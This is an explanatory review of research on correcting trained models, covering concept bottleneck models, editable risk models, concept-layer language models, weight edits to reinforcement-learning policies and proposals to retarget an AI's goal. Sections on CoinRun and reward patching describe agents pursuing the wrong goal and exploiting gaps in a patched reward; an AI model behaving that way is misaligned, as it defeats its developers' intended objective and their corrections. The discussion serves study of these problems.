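Concept bottleneck models usually need training pictures labelled for every concept, and this labelling is expensive. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2023), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid most of it by starting from a trained network. For each concept, they take about 50 pairs of pictures with and without it, and find a direction in the network's activations that separates the two groups. A new picture's score for the concept is how far its activations lie along that direction. They then fit a weighted sum of these scores to make the final prediction.

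The labelled pictures can come from a different dataset. On a task with 200 bird species, an ordinary concept bottleneck model needed 20 times as many concept labels to perform similarly. CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space, can replace the labelled pictures by turning a word such as "thorns" into a direction. However, CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts such as blue-whitish veils, so medical uses still need labels from experts, whose time is expensive.

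Predicting from concepts alone can also lower accuracy, so the researchers tested a hybrid in which a second predictor uses the network's full activations to make up for what the concepts miss.

| Task | Original network | Concepts only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| 100 kinds of object | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| 200 bird species | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
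| Skin lesions (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions from another collection (same scale) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the concepts-only version as comparable to the original on every task except the one with 100 kinds of object. That seems generous, since it lost 11 percentage points on the task with 10 kinds. But it nearly matched the original on the first set of skin lesions with eight concepts, so the size of the loss depends heavily on whether the list of concepts suits the task.

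### Removing a bad rule by hand

To test whether people could correct such a model, the researchers created spurious rules. In one case, every training picture of a table also contained a dog, but no test picture of a table did. The editor sets the weight of "dog" in the decision about tables to zero, and can then scale up the remaining weights to keep the total unchanged. The table shows average accuracy over ten such cases.

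| Correction | Concepts only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 65.7% |
| Remove the concept | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| Remove it and rescale the other weights | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| Fine-tune on pictures like those in the test | 85.9% | 86.1% |

The edit takes almost no time and needs no new pictures, but it produced less than half the improvement that fine-tuning did. An operator who already has suitable pictures should therefore probably fine-tune. Editing is more useful when the operator knows what is wrong but has no pictures of the new conditions.

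In those tests the editor knew which concept was spurious. In another test, 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers edited models without being told which concept was spurious. For each of nine models, the volunteers saw the ten concepts that counted most towards one class and removed any that looked unhelpful. They took about 34 seconds per model, and accuracy on that class rose from 62.0% to 71.9% on average. Removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%.

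This is good evidence that readable concepts help people find faults as well as fix them. Every volunteer improved accuracy on average, but only eight did so on all nine models. The volunteers didn't see how their edits affected accuracy until they had finished, so an operator who tested each edit could probably avoid some of their mistakes.

### Information that bypasses the concepts

The hybrid model keeps its accuracy by letting information reach the decision without passing through a named concept, but this also makes it harder to correct. After the editor removes "dog" from the concepts, the second predictor may still detect the dog, which probably explains why the edit helped the hybrid less. But the difference was small in the study with volunteers, whose edits improved the hybrid by 9.4 percentage points and the concepts-only version by 9.9.

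A model can also pass hidden information through the concept scores themselves. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite earlier studies that found that concept bottleneck models trained as a single unit encode more than the named concepts. In the mole example, suppose one hospital sees more cancer patients than another. The model might learn to give a slightly higher veil score to every picture from that hospital. A dermatologist could then read a score of 0.15 as faint evidence of a veil, when part of that score reflects which hospital took the picture.

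Such leakage weakens both kinds of correction. Removing a concept may leave its information in the other scores, and overwriting a score may discard something else that the decision relied on. The post-hoc method should reduce leakage because it learns each concept from separate pictures and then fixes its direction. Leakage is still possible because a direction for "veil" may also respond to anything that tends to appear alongside veils.

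### Correcting the training data without retraining

Sometimes the fault comes from mistakes in the training data, for example if annotators overlooked the veil in some of the pictures. The obvious remedy is to correct the labels and train again. Hu and colleagues instead estimate where retraining would have taken the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} \approx \theta - H^{-1}\left(\nabla L_{\text{corrected}} - \nabla L_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

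Here $\theta$ is the weights of the concept predictor, and the two gradients measure how the loss changes with those weights under the corrected labels and under the wrong ones. The matrix $H$ measures how quickly the gradient of the total loss changes as the weights change.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight, $\theta$, that estimates how common veils are and is fitted by least squares to four labels, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The best fit is 0.25, their average. If the first label should have been 1, the corrected label's gradient is $0.25 - 1 = -0.75$ and the wrong label's is $0.25 - 0 = 0.25$, a difference of $-1$. With four examples $H$ is 4, so the new weight is $0.25 + 1/4 = 0.5$, exactly the average of the corrected labels. In a neural network the result is only approximate, because the loss is more complicated.

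The method then updates the second part of the model in the same way, because its inputs have changed. Hu and colleagues tested it on knee X-rays with three kinds of correction. The F1 score in the table combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, where 1 is perfect.

| Correction | F1 after retraining | F1 after editing | Retraining time | Editing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change wrong concept labels | 0.883 | 0.881 | 298 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
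| Remove a concept | 0.845 | 0.840 | 259 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Remove training examples | 0.881 | 0.880 | 319 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

Editing took less than 1% of the time that retraining did, and the results were similar for birds and for celebrities' faces. But the matching scores are limited evidence that the edits worked, because an unedited model might have scored nearly as well. The researchers changed one random concept label in 3% of the examples, or removed a random 3% of the examples, and neither change was likely to affect the model much.

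Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*. They mislabeled the species in 10% of the bird pictures, trained a model on them, and then removed the mislabeled pictures in ten rounds, editing the already edited model each time. Accuracy rose from about 77.3% to 79.6%, within 0.2 percentage points of retraining. When they removed concepts instead, the edited model stayed somewhat below the retrained one, but the gap didn't grow.

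This is much better than the collapse that many weight-editing methods cause in language models, perhaps because each of these edits is meant to approximate the weights that retraining would produce. But ten rounds is a short sequence, and the researchers knew exactly which examples were bad, whereas an operator would have to find them first.

The method also works fairly well for deletion. Hu and colleagues tested it with an attack that scores how likely a picture is to have been in the training data. The average score was 0.0635 for 200 training pictures and 0.0495 for pictures the model had never seen. After the researchers edited the model to remove the training pictures, the average score for those pictures fell to 0.0521, about four-fifths of the way to the level for unseen pictures.

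### Physicians who edited risk models

Some models are simple enough for people to read in full. A generalized additive model adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information about a patient:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + f_1(\text{age}) + f_2(\text{temperature}) + \dots$$

Each $f$ is a curve that an editor can view and redraw without changing the others. For *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), Wang, Kale and colleagues built GAM Changer, a program for editing these curves with a mouse, and used it with two physicians on their own research team.

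One model predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia, using data from 14,199 patients. In the model, having asthma lowered the predicted risk, probably because patients with asthma had received care sooner and so more of them survived. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might therefore have turned away people who needed treatment. The researchers removed the effect of asthma from the risk score.

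This is perhaps the clearest case for a model that people can inspect. The pattern was real in the records, so using it would have improved the model's score on more records from the same source, and retraining on them would have produced the same rule again. To find the problem, someone had to see the rule and know why it was dangerous.

Other corrections depended more on judgement. The model's predicted risk of death fell sharply after the age of 100, so the team raised it to the level for slightly younger patients. This lowered overall accuracy by 0.04 percentage points, and the model wrongly predicted death for two more of the 28 patients affected. The physicians preferred this to possibly denying care to very old people without good evidence that their risk was lower.

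In a second model, which predicted whether children needed treatment for sepsis, a physician smoothed out a peak in predicted risk at 96°F that had no physiological explanation. Because missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm, the physician also raised the predicted risk for children with very low blood pressure readings, even though many of these readings were probably errors. Wang and colleagues note that they might edit a model for prostate cancer screening in the opposite direction, since false alarms do more harm there.

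The edited sepsis model was due to be adapted for use in a large hospital, but the case studies didn't measure whether patients received better care. Both physicians had helped to develop the program, so other doctors might find it harder to use. Seven data scientists from outside the team found it easy to use but disagreed about what to correct. In a model of loan repayment, applicants with almost no debt scored worse than those with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, perhaps because such applicants had little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the score anyway, and one of them said people shouldn't be penalized for having no debt.

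### When people edit in mistakes

One of the data scientists worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". GAM Changer reduces this risk by showing how each edit affects accuracy for different groups, recording every change and letting the editor undo it. Wang and colleagues accept that these safeguards can't prevent harmful or malicious edits.

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, measured how much people's edits can help or harm. Their program, CoExplain, shows a neural network's decisions as a tree of simple rules, such as whether a house's living area exceeds a certain size. The user can rewrite the rules, and CoExplain converts them back into a network. It can also adjust the user's thresholds or rearrange the rules to improve accuracy.

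The study divided 43 people from a university into three groups. One group could only read the rules, another could edit them by hand, and the third could edit them with the program's help. The tasks were to predict incomes, house prices and heart disease. For each task, the researchers deliberately gave the participants guidelines based on one part of the data and trained the AI on a different part.

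| Measure | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the AI's part of the data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guidelines' part of the data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Average editing time | – | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

Editing moved the AI towards what the participants had learned. This corrects the AI if the guidelines describe the conditions in which it will work, but editing by hand lowers performance by 19 percentage points if the AI's own data describes those conditions better. The improvement in the second row is less certain, because the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant and the effect varied between tasks.

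Editing helped people understand the AI. In the heart disease task, people who had edited the rules by hand predicted the AI's answers correctly 89.2% of the time without seeing the rules, compared with 60.5% for those who had only read them. But people naturally find it easier to predict a system that follows their own rules. In an earlier study with 14 participants, Chen and colleagues found that most participants preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones, which could be dangerous when intuition is wrong.

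A preview might help people notice a bad edit before they commit to it. Lee and Teo tested this in *RuleEdit* with 21 therapists, other health workers and students, who judged videos of stroke patients' movements with the help of a neural network. The program also applied a few simple rules to each video and showed a warning when the rules contradicted the network. Participants accepted 37.9% of the network's wrong answers with these warnings and 58.4% without them.

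The participants then edited the rules, which the program combined with the network's prediction. All of them saw a forecast of how their edit would change performance. When they also saw a map of how similar patients would move between categories, the average improvement for the patient in question rose from 11.5% to 36.4%. But when Lee and Teo applied the edits to other patients, those made with the map lowered performance by 5.1%, while those made without it raised performance by 2.4%. The map apparently led people to fit their rules too closely to one patient.

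RuleEdit shows that an expert's correction can be sensible for one patient but wrong for most others, so operators of editable models have good reason to preview each change on a wide range of cases. It doesn't test whether internal representations are easy to edit, because it leaves the network's weights unchanged.

### Language models with a concept layer

Language models are harder to build this way because nobody can easily list all the concepts needed to write about any subject. Researchers therefore began with language models that only classify text. *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (2024) describes one that classifies reviews as positive or negative. Switching off its "overpriced" concept changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive. This is a correction if the operator wants to judge products by quality alone, but a mistake if the operator wants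 to know whether customers were satisfied. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) extended the design to models that write text, letting operators use the concepts to reduce toxic language.

Guide Labs built a larger model, Steerling-8B, with 8 billion weights and a layer of named concepts that its predictions pass through. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that the model's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The loss in accuracy therefore seems moderate, though the difference in training makes it hard to tell how much of the loss comes from the concept layer. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Guide Labs describes the loss as a small overhead that stays fixed as models get larger.

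Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes how an operator could correct the model. If the model writes something harmful, such as instructions for making explosives, the operator first finds the concepts that contributed to the text and the training documents behind it, then suppresses those concepts whenever the model runs. This is a form of steering in which the operator can choose from a list of named concepts instead of collecting examples to construct a direction. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), such controls can replace thousands of safety training examples.

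These are the developer's own demonstrations. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* notes that Steerling-8B is a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. An operator would still need to know how often suppression works when users reword a request, and whether it degrades harmless answers about topics such as mining or fireworks.

A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises a more basic doubt. The company appears to train the model's internal activations to match the labelled concepts, which could make the model look interpretable even if those concepts have little effect on what it writes. The suppression experiments partly answer this objection, because suppressing a concept could hardly change the text if the concept had no effect. But they don't show that a concept contains everything its label describes and nothing else. A concept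 labelled "explosives" might also carry information about chemistry in general, and some information about explosives might reach the output through other concepts.

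## How does correcting a reinforcement-learning agent compare?

An edit to an agent is usually easier to check than an edit to a language model, because a simulator can run the agent through thousands of complete attempts. But most of the agents that researchers have edited take little compute to retrain, and the most successful repairs so far have added a new controller to the network instead of correcting what it had learned.

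### Changing the reward or showing the right behaviour

When an agent misbehaves, its developers normally change the reward or collect demonstrations of the right behaviour, then train it again. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why this is difficult with the example of a household robot that has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs but crashes when its owner wants a glass one. Retraining by reward takes substantial resources and requires the owner to design a good reward, while demonstrating many variations of the task takes a lot of the owner's time.

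One method of correcting an agent needs fewer demonstrations. The owner shows the robot once how to fetch the glass mug, and a program searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the existing policy act as demonstrated. If swapping in a ceramic mug would have worked, the program prompts the owner to say whether the material should matter. If the owner says no, the program copies the demonstration with mugs of other materials and fine-tunes the policy on the copies. The method doesn't require access to the network's internal representations, but it does need a list of the features that might vary and a way to edit them in the picture.

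Developers can also learn from the moments when a supervisor takes over. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) treat a driver taking the wheel as evidence that the situation was bad, and a driver leaving the car alone as evidence that it was acceptable. Their system learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute of driving.

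### A wrong goal behind a correct reward

The CoinRun agent shows why changing the reward may not help. Its reward was correct, but because the coin was always at the right-hand end in training, any policy $\pi$ would have earned just as much from a reward for reaching the end:

$$E_{\text{training}}[R_{\text{coin}} \mid \pi] = E_{\text{training}}[R_{\text{end}} \mid \pi]$$

Training adjusts the policy according to the reward, which did not distinguish between the two goals. Raising the reward for the coin or training longer on the same levels would have reinforced both goals equally.

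An agent's score can also make a fault look like partial success. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels. A script that alternated at random between running right and jumping right collected it in 55.50%, since the coin often lies on the way. The agent's small lead may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it, whereas an agent trained by a different method went back for the coin.

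Training on more varied levels removed the fault. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later found coins placed anywhere. A similar remedy worked less well in a maze game, where a mouse had learned to run to the top right corner because the cheese was always there. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large.

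The remedy is therefore simple once someone suspects the agent has confused two particular goals. Looking inside the network might help raise that suspicion, but it matters which part one examines. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward during training. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor had learned to move in a direction, while the critic had learned to value a location. An operator who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have been wrong about how the agent chose its actions.

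### Moving a target and changing a plan

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried to redirect a simulated mouse that had learned to solve mazes with the cheese near the top right corner. They found eleven channels, or grids of activations, in its neural network that track the cheese's location. They could partly control where the mouse went by changing these activations while the network ran, without changing any weights. One way was to copy the activations from a maze with the cheese somewhere else.

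This worked much less well for some places than for others. When the copied activations came from a maze with the cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually still went to the top right, where the cheese had been in training. At least two things therefore seem to influence where the mouse goes, the cheese and the corner, and changing the first influence leaves the second in place. This is a problem for an operator, since the attraction to the corner is the fault, and for proposals to give an agent a new goal by choosing one of the concepts it has learned.

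In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They trained probes to read from the agent's activations which way it would later move and push the boxes. When they added the probes' directions to the activations, the agent's plan changed and its behaviour followed the new plan. This is good evidence that the agent uses the plan, but the method steers only one attempt at a puzzle. It doesn't change the agent's weights, and the agent still tries to solve the puzzle.

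### Overwriting what an agent believes about its surroundings

An operator can intervene on the labelled concepts in an agent built with a concept bottleneck. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) uses this design in a game of tag between two teams of robots, in which one team defends a location and the other tries to reach it. The defenders' policy predicts concepts such as which attacker to pursue and whether that attacker is close enough to tag. In one version the robots act on these concepts alone, while in another the policy also uses a residual, a set of unnamed numbers meant to carry whatever the concepts leave out.

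If a robot wrongly predicts that an attacker is out of range, an operator can overwrite the prediction. This proved useful when the researchers moved policies from a simulator to four real robots, where prediction errors were more common because real robots move differently from simulated ones. But an operator can't overwrite the residual, because nobody knows what its numbers should be, so its errors persist. The researchers expect corrections to work less well as the residual grows. Their results suggest this, but they left a full test for later work.

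Labelling concepts is a larger problem for agents than for classifiers, because an agent may pass through millions of situations in training. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani et al., 2024) reduced the number of labels to 500 or fewer in three simple environments and 5,000 or fewer in two harder ones, without lowering the reward. The method trains several concept predictors and selects the examples on which their predictions differ most for labelling. It also collects new examples as the policy improves, because a more skilled agent reaches new situations.

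One of the environments is DoorKey, where the agent has to find a key and get through a locked door. Changing the "door open" concept changed the agent's action. Like the dermatologist's correction, this fixes one decision and leaves the faulty predictor unchanged. But the dermatologist makes one correction per patient, while an agent may need one at every step, so an operator would probably have to automate the corrections or retrain the predictor.

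### Astra's repair of a stuck car

In the same post as their work on the looping Qwen model, Takehi and colleagues also repaired an agent's weights. The agent was trained in Kinetix, a physics game, to drive a car that has to jump over a strip to reach a box. The car must back up first to gain speed, but the trained policy drove straight into a ramp and stalled.

The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the policy's 171,664 weights as text and a recording of one failed attempt. Astra had no tools and could not run the network. In a single reply, it changed about 6,000 of the weights (3.5%). The original policy had failed in all 256 test attempts, and the edited one succeeded in all 1,024.

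If those attempts are a fair sample of the task, a run of 1,024 successes means the true failure rate is very probably below 0.3%. The edit clearly works, but as Maier points out, this is one task and one edit, so the result is weak evidence of how often Astra would succeed with other faults.

According to Kundu, Astra built a side route that uses only a handful of units per layer. This route controls the car until it is past the ramp, and then the original network takes over. Kundu also tried similar repairs with Claude Opus 5.5 on two smaller policies. In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill that is too steep for its engine, but the trained policy always pushed right. In LunarLander, a spacecraft hovered and never landed. Claude had five attempts at each, with no chance to test its edits.

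| Policy | Number of weights | Success before | Success after | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetix car (Astra, one edit) | 171,664 | 0% | 100% | 3.5% |
| MountainCar (Claude, five edits) | 4,547 | 0% | 99.9–100% | 1.5% in the best edit, 5.8% in the median one |
| LunarLander (Claude, five edits) | 4,996 | 0% | 67.7–85.6% | 19.2% in both the best and the median edit |

The MountainCar edits all turn one unit into a detector of the car's direction. The unit computes

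$$\tanh(1000\,v)$$

where $v$ is the car's velocity (one edit used 10,000 instead of 1,000). At a velocity of 0.01 the result is almost exactly 1, and at −0.01 it is almost exactly −1. The edited weights then push the car whichever way it is already moving, which builds up speed until it can climb the hill. This is a textbook solution, and a one-line program that follows the same rule also succeeds every time. For LunarLander, Claude rebuilt a well-known landing program inside the network from memory.

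Kundu calls these edits "grafted controllers, not repairs". In nine of the ten, the trained units no longer determine what the agent does. An operator who only needs the car to reach the top may not mind, but the method requires an editor that already knows a good solution. The method would also be a poor way to correct one fault in a policy with many other skills. Claude did describe the faults accurately. It noticed, for example, that the lander controlled its vertical speed but hardly responded to its height. No attempt identified the misleading training rewards that caused the faults. Those rewards were not visible in the weights or source code.

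Other studies don't settle how targeted such edits can be. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study by Lehmann in which Astra rebuilt game policies and Claude Opus 5.5 made small edits, roughly the reverse of the pattern above. It also cites Nusrat and Nusrat, who had Claude repair medical decision networks of 433 weights by changing a median of three.

Weaker models may be able to identify what a network is doing but fail to repair it. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, Crayton (2026) tested a midsize open model on networks of 1,218 weights. The model identified the program a network was running in 62 of 66 replies, but repaired only 4 of 18 networks that Crayton had damaged in one place. Its median patch changed one of the two entries that needed changing. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for this kind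 of editing, similarly concludes that models still lack the precision to make targeted patches.

### Patching the reward model

When an agent learns from a reward model, its faults may come from that model, and developers can edit the reward model instead of the policy. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) introduced a way to do this in November. Its reward model learns from demonstrations and gives high rewards for states that resemble them, but it can also reward states it shouldn't. For instance, a model trained on demonstrations of walking might reward an unusual stationary pose, and a robot could learn to hold that pose instead of walking.

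The method corrects such errors in three steps:

1. A search looks for suspicious states that receive a high reward. In the main experiments, a state is suspicious if any of its measurements falls outside the range in the demonstrations.
2. For each such state, the method creates a patch that lowers the reward for states with a similar internal representation.
3. It checks the patch against states from the demonstrations, and rejects or narrows any patch that lowers their reward.

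With a single patch, and leaving out some details, the new reward is

$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} - s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the patch's centre in the reward model's internal representation, $s$ is the patch's strength and $\sigma$ is its width. Rewards cannot fall below zero. The design resembles GRACE, which the researchers cite as a precedent, except that a patch's effect fades gradually with distance.

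A policy could exploit the reward that the patch leaves in place. Suppose every stationary pose earns 0.9 and walking earns 0.7. A patch with $s = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 1$ lowers the reward to 0.1 at its centre, about 0.41 at a distance of 1, and about 0.79 at a distance of 2. A slightly different stationary pose, at a distance of 2, therefore still earns more than walking.

Reinforcement learning tends to find gaps in a reward patch because it tries many behaviours and reinforces those that score well. A fact edit that misses some rephrasings, by contrast, fails only when a user happens to choose one of them. Widening the patch to $\sigma = 3$ would lower the reward at a distance of 2 to about 0.26, but might also lower the reward for walking if its representation is nearby. Developers should therefore train a policy on the patched reward, see what it does, and search for errors again.

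A patched reward also doesn't change an agent already in use until someone trains the agent further. It couldn't have fixed the CoinRun agent, whose reward was correct. It can be useful when a judgement is expensive, such as a human review, because the developers need that judgement only while building the patch. Malomgré and Simoens note that simple rules may be easier to check directly at every step.

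### How agents and language models differ

In small grid games, researchers can locate some things in an agent more easily than they can locate facts in a language model, because each input corresponds to a known square. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) plotted the first layer's weights as a map and could see, for example, the row where the player's paddle moves. When they showed Astra a network trained only briefly on the game Whac-A-Mole, it correctly identified which six of the nine holes the network used. Reading weights this way could reveal gaps in an agent's training.

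But Astra mostly failed to identify what the agents' actions did. For instance, it didn't detect that the Whac-A-Mole player hits a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action. A wrong goal concerns what an agent does with the objects around it, so a map of where those objects appear may not reveal that the goal is wrong.

The clearest advantage of agents is that edits to them are easier to check. Kundu ran each edited policy on 1,024 attempts and traced a single failure in MountainCar to a detail of the edit. Four of the five edits made the car start by moving left, and in one attempt it hit the left-hand wall and ran out of time. An edited language model is harder to test this way because nobody can list all the questions users might ask it. But a simulator tests only the situations its developers include, and the original CoinRun levels would never have exposed the agent's wrong goal.

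Agents also need this kind of testing more, because each action changes the situation in which the agent chooses the next one. Spencer and colleagues note that even a slight mismatch between a learner and an expert can lead to compounding errors. If an edit changes an agent's action with probability $p$ at each of $T$ steps, and the steps are independent, the probability that it changes at least one action is

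$$1 - (1 - p)^T$$

If an edit changes each action with independent probability $p = 0.01$, an attempt of $T = 200$ actions has about an 87% chance of including at least one changed action. After the first change, the agent may face situations that the original policy would never have reached.

The share of correct actions is therefore a poor measure of a repair. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), one repair raised a policy's accuracy to 98.4% but made it violate its requirement. The researchers found the violation with model checking, which calculates the probability that a policy meets a requirement instead of estimating it from sample runs. A further repair fixed it. Changed actions can also be harmless or helpful. Kundu's edited landers disagreed with the standard landing program in 10–14% of situations, yet the best of them landed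 between the flags in 85.6% of attempts, compared with 80.3% for the standard program.

Retraining is often a realistic alternative for agents. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a driving policy with 68 million weights that trains in under a day on one machine with eight graphics processors. *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, by Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, presents a driving simulator that runs up to 10.5 million agent steps per second on eight processors, though their full training needs only one processor. When training takes this little time and hardware, a developer who knows what went wrong can add the missing situations and train again. Retraining is less practical for robots that must learn in the real world, because each attempt takes time and may damage something.

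*'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) notes that Takehi and colleagues did not establish that direct editing is generally faster, cheaper or more effective than training. Goedecke argues that normal training remains the best way to update a network. MountainCar is a partial exception. In Kundu's experiments, standard training with the game's own reward never reached the flag, even after five million steps, while each of Claude's edits succeeded almost every time. Editing worked because Claude already had a solution that training had not found.

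These contrasts are a matter of degree, because developers now train leading language models with reinforcement learning too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and describes it as state-of-the-art at using computers and browsers. A language model using a computer also acts step by step, and changing one command can change the files or pages it works with next. Its operators can rerun coding tasks that have automatic tests, much as they would in a simulator, but they have no simulator for every task a user might give it.

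## Could an agent's goal be rewritten inside the network?

Nobody has yet shown that an operator can find an agent's goal in one place inside a network and swap it for another. Some alignment researchers expect this to become possible, and it would correct an agent much more directly than retraining. The closest thing in practical use today is an agent built on a language model, which takes its goal as text that the operator can rewrite.

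### Choosing a goal the system already understands

In training by reward, the developer rewards good outcomes and hopes that the agent learns the intended goal from them, but the CoinRun agent didn't. An alternative, which its supporters call goal selection from learned knowledge, is to let a system learn about the world by any method that works, then find the system's existing representation of what the developer wants and make that the goal.

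Supporters compare rewriting an agent's goal inside the network to teaching an alien what kindness means without a shared language. A teacher could show the alien many examples of people helping each other, but the alien might settle on a related idea, such as charity. A teacher who could read the alien's mind could wait until it thought of kindness and then signal that this was the right idea.

There is some reason to expect that a system trained by prediction will have good concepts from which to choose a goal. Learning by prediction compares the system's whole guess with what happened, while a reward is a single number, so each example teaches the system more. The contrast with reinforcement learning may be less sharp than it sounds, though, because rewarding a language model may mostly strengthen goals for which it already has concepts. Reward training would then also select from learned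 knowledge, but less explicitly.

### Retargeting a search

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made the best-known proposal of this kind in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). It is usually called "Just Retarget the Search", where a search is a process that takes in a goal and returns a plan for reaching it. The proposal rests on two assumptions:

- The network has an internal concept that matches the goal people want to give it, such as doing what the user intends. This relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds learning about the same world tend to form the same concepts.
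- The network has developed a general search process that works for many different targets.

If both are true, the developer can proceed in three steps:

1. Find the concept that corresponds to the wanted goal.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it aims at that concept.

By setting the goal directly, the developer would remove the risk that a system trained towards one goal ends up pursuing another, but people would still have to choose the goal well. Wentworth expects the first step to be more like writing the goal in the network's own "concept-language" than picking a concept from a list, and guesses that "user intention" would be easier to write than "human values".

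The proposal is mainly about training, but it is also appealing for correction. If the goal sat in one readable place, an operator who had chosen a bad target could repeat the third step with a different one, and could restore the old target if the new one turned out worse. For the CoinRun agent, this would mean changing the target from the end of the level to the coin while keeping the agent's skill at dodging obstacles.

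An operator can try again only while they still control the system. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. Wentworth also suggests that a system without a general search may not be very dangerous. Such a system may be unlikely to cause the worst catastrophes, but its operator still needs a way to correct it if it has learned the wrong goal.

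### Raising the value of a concept

Steven Byrnes takes a different route in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023). The plan is for future agents that work somewhat like the human brain, in which a critic scores each thought or plan and the agent acts on those that score well. As a rough model, the score is a weighted sum:

$$V = \sum_i w_i a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is how strongly the plan involves concept $i$, and $w_i$ is the value the critic has attached to that concept. The developer gets the agent to think about the wanted concept, perhaps by showing it a video of someone talking about "human flourishing", and records which activations respond. The developer then sets the value of that concept very high.

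Suppose an agent of this kind values the end of the level at 1 and coins at 0.2. A plan involving only the end of the level scores 1 and a plan involving only the coin scores 0.2, so the agent ignores the coin. Swapping the two values makes the agent choose the coin instead, without changing what it knows about levels or coins.

This edit wouldn't have changed the real CoinRun agent's behavior until the agent trained again, because it didn't use its critic to choose moves. The plan requires an agent that uses its critic when choosing each move.

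Even then, the edit could have side effects. If the developer set all the other values to zero, the agent might neglect to recharge its battery unless it worked out each time that recharging served its goal. Byrnes would therefore let useful steps regain some value through experience. But the agent might come to pursue those steps for their own sake, because its design doesn't separate means from ends. Byrnes claims only that the plan might work.

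### Goals written in plain language

The remaining proposal does not require access to the network. An operator gives a language-model agent its goal in a written sentence, and corrects the goal by rewriting that sentence. Anyone can read the goal, and replacing it takes almost no effort.

Rewriting the sentence that states an agent's goal has far more practical support than the other two proposals because operators already direct agents with written instructions. However, the sentence is only one influence on what the agent does. Training can leave habits that an instruction doesn't remove, and the agent acts on the model's interpretation of the goal. Rewriting the sentence therefore may not fix the cause of a fault.

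### Would the agent's skills follow the new goal?

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, questioned the second assumption in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. A network that can perform $10^{15}$ operations cannot search through $10^{100}$ plans, so it might consider ten, or a million, and choose the best. Most of the work is then in generating those plans. If an agent has learned to generate ten ways of reaching the end of the level, retargeting the final choice to the coin will only select whichever of the ten passes closest to it.

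Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program. Stockfish searches through possible moves and relies on shortcuts to judge which ones are likely to win. Suppose someone changed its goal to getting as many pawns as possible. The search could use the new goal, but the shortcuts would no longer apply, and its table of solved endgames would be useless. Finding equally good shortcuts for pawns would probably take a new round of learning.

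Wentworth replied that a search can generate shortcuts for itself by relaxation, which means temporarily ignoring some of the constraints. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and first explore the squares that are closest to the cheese in a straight line. Along a row of squares numbered 0 to 10, this estimate of the remaining distance is

$$h(x) = |x - t|$$

where $x$ is a square and $t$ is the target. Suppose the mouse is on square 5 and the operator moves the target from 10 to 0. The estimate for square 4 falls from 6 to 4, and the estimate for square 6 rises from 4 to 6, so the search now tries the left first. But if the network had simply memorised the distances to square 10, it would still try the right first, and with time for only a few plans it might never find the cheese.

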